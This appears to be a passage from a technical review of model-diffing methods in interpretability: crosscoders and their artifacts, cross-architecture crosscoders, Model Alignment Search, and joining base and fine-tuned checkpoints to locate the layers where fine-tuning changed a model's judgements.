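The score can mislead in two ways, the first of which is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. Training sets each length *d* in the crosscoder to minimise the squared error plus the penalty. With a penalty weight of 1, the chat model's part of this sum is (1 − *d*)² + *d*, which is lowest at *d* = 0.5. The base model's part is (0.4 − *d*)² + *d*, which is lowest at *d* = 0. The feature therefore gets a score of exactly 1, although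 the base model represents the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength.

The crosscoder can also wrongly split a shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. One shared feature with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 units to the penalty. If the two separate features are always active together, they also add 2 units, so the penalty does not favor the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

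To detect both problems, they rescale each feature's chat direction to best fit the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model's activations, and divide the first scaling factor by the second. The ratio should be near 0 for a new feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example it is 0.4. Repeating the test on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and then on the part it rebuilt, helps show which problem occurred.

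They applied this to the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model. Many of these were indistinguishable from shared features on the test for splitting, and others showed clear signs of shrinkage.

The BatchTopK crosscoder addresses both problems by replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features, an average of 100 per token in this experiment. Training no longer rewards shrinking a useful direction, and a split concept uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one. The crosscoder's chat-only features showed almost no sign of either problem and included features for false information, personal questions and several different reasons to refuse a request.

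### Crosscoders for unrelated models

A crosscoder doesn't need shared coordinates, because it learns a separate direction for each model. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one on the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 100 million pairs of matched tokens. They note that crosscoders tend towards shared features, since a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error for both. Among the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama, the Llama direction made up on average only 89% of the two directions' combined length.

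Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving some features for each model in advance and fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. They tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. But it usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts that had ended up among the reserved features. They accept this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

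Two features found in the real models were a Qwen feature that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature.

The new design makes reserved features exclusive to one model by definition, so the researchers needed an independent check that these features really were exclusive. They fitted a linear map between the two models' activations and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models with the feature and had a third language model rate how similar the effects were. Effects that did not transfer at all were more common among the reserved features than among the standard crosscoder's most one-sided features.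 This supports the design, but the linear map may also translate some shared features poorly, particularly those with little variance, which would make them look exclusive.

### Aligning only what carries one variable

Crosscoders search for differences without being told what to look for. If researchers already have a question about a specific variable, they can align only the part of each representation that carries it. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, trains a rotation for each network, which may also scale its activations uniformly, so that the first few rotated coordinates hold the variable. The test is to copy those coordinates from one network into the other. If *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> are the two networks' activations, written as columns, network A continues from

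$$h_A' = Q_A^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_A h_A + D\,Q_B h_B\big].$$

*Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are the trained matrices, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Suppose both networks count objects and then produce one response token per object. A has been given three objects and B five. If the chosen coordinates hold the count, replacing A's values with B's should make A produce five tokens, while the rest of A's activation stays the same.

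Grant trains the rotations on swaps in both directions and on swaps between two inputs to the same network, which discourages the chosen coordinates from including irrelevant activity. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected output in the worse-performing direction.

Model Alignment Search is a stricter test than stitching, which replaces the receiver's whole activation and can use any information in the sender's. In small recurrent networks trained to count, stitching gave nearly perfect results with a rank-2 matrix, while Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions. Model Alignment Search also showed that networks trained to report the count, round it, or give its remainder after division by 4 represent numbers differently.

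The test on fine-tuned language models is less specific. Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on either toxic or non-toxic text. Swaps between two toxic models worked better than swaps between a toxic and a non-toxic model, but swaps between two non-toxic models did not work better than mixed swaps. The rotations learned to transfer whatever determined the next tokens, so the result shows that the two kinds of model differ but does not isolate a subspace for toxicity. Grant also cautions that the method cannot guarantee that a swap moves only the relevant activity.

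### Joining two checkpoints without a map

One can find the layers that changed a behaviour by joining two checkpoints of the same model at different depths and seeing which half determines the result. Laubrock (2026) used this method in *Represented but misread* to study how well language models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, made these judgements worse on average across six model families. Linear probes on the models' activations could still distinguish the two kinds of text.

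Laubrock measured each model's judgements by its sensitivity, *d*′. A *d*′ of 0 means that the model's preference for the answer "AI" carries no information, and a negative *d*′ means that human texts tend to get a stronger preference for "AI" than AI texts do. At a *d*′ of 0.43, a random AI text gets a stronger preference for "AI" than a random human text about 62% of the time.

In two 32-layer models, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the change came with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example conversations. Laubrock joined the early layers of one checkpoint to the remaining layers of the other and passed the residual stream between them unchanged. The table gives *d*′ on 238 textbook summaries, with the number of early layers in brackets.

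| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Base early layers, fine-tuned late layers | Fine-tuned early layers, base late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (8) | −0.50 (8) |
| OLMo 2 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16) | −0.48 (6) |

The early layers determined the outcome in both models. Taking the first eight layers from the base model was enough to restore Apertus's judgement, even though the other 24 came from the fine-tuned model. On short chat messages, early base layers still removed much or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but eight early fine-tuned layers did not produce it, and Apertus needed 16 to show it.

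### Was the join itself harmless?

A join could disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the judgement, so Laubrock ran several checks. In one, CKA between the two checkpoints was 0.97 or higher on the texts' tokens. This is weak support for joining them without a map, because rotating one checkpoint's residual stream would leave CKA unchanged but still ruin the join. Laubrock also notes that 238 texts are few enough to inflate CKA.

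The behavioural checks are more convincing. The joined models' perplexity stayed between 6.0 and 6.7 for Apertus and between 8.2 and 9.4 for OLMo 2, so they still predicted text fluently. Models joined at the very bottom or top had nearly the same *d*′ as the intact checkpoints, differing by at most 0.12. Fine-tuning had changed little on a control task that involved judging whether statements about assorted facts were true, and the joined models scored within 0.08 of the range between their two parents.

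On the textbook summaries, however, 10 of the 36 joined models fell reliably outside that range. Apertus had a *d*′ of −0.50 with eight fine-tuned layers, well below both parents, and 0.73 with only one, above both. The control task does not explain this, because both models were good at it. When judgements are close to chance, small disturbances may reorder the texts. The results therefore point to the early layers, but one can't tell from the table how much each layer contributed.

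Fine-tuning changed a second judgement much more, so the result was clearer. Both base models were poor at judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and fine-tuning corrected this. On 300 pairs of statements, Apertus's *d*′ rose from −0.87 to 4.15, the highest value the test could measure. When the first 8 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, *d*′ was still 4.15. It fell to 1.33 with 12 base layers and to −0.94 with 16, so the improvement depended mostly on layers 9 to 16. OLMo 2's improvement also disappeared between 8 and 16 base layers.

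### Which tokens carry the change?

Joining checkpoints swaps the residual stream for every token at once. To narrow the search, Laubrock used activation patching, which swaps it only for selected tokens. For the textbook summaries, swapping the activations of the text's own tokens at layer 16 had almost no effect. Swapping those of the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the whole difference between the two models. Apertus's fine-tuned model rose from −0.04 to 0.41 when given the base model's activations at those tokens, and the base model fell from 0.43 to −0.42 when given the fine-tuned model's.

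Laubrock concludes that fine-tuning mainly changed how the models read out information they already represented. The conclusion is strongest for the middle layers and above. In Apertus's lower layers, the text's own tokens carried part of the change. For negated statements in OLMo 2, the statement's tokens at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had changed how that model represented the statement itself.

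Most tokens in these prompts belong to the text, where the representations changed least, so a regression fitted to all tokens together would mainly measure that part. Fitting and scoring the tokens after the text separately would make the change much easier to find.

### The layers that change most

Li and colleagues found that the layers whose activations changed most are often not the layers that matter most, so looking for the largest changes is easier than making these exchanges but can point to the wrong layers. In their models, the largest changes were in roughly the last tenth of the layers. To find which components each fine-tuned model relied on, they removed the key information from its inputs, for example by masking the words that reveal whether a film review is positive. They then used gradients to estimate how much the resulting change along each connection between components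 affected the model's preference for the right answer.

The most important connections were concentrated in a few layers. The gradient-based ranking is only approximate, so Li and colleagues checked it by intervening on the connections directly. Replacing the signals along the 400 top-ranked connections with those from the masked inputs reduced performance by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and task. Doing the same to 400 random connections reduced it by 44% to 67%.

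One likely reason for the mismatch is that a small change in an early layer can alter the input to every later layer. The activations may therefore differ most near the output even if the decisive weights are in much earlier layers.

The importance scores identify what the fine-tuned model needs for a task, which can include components that the base model already used in the same way. Exchanging layers between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints tests the change itself, so it is the better way to find where fine-tuning altered a behaviour.
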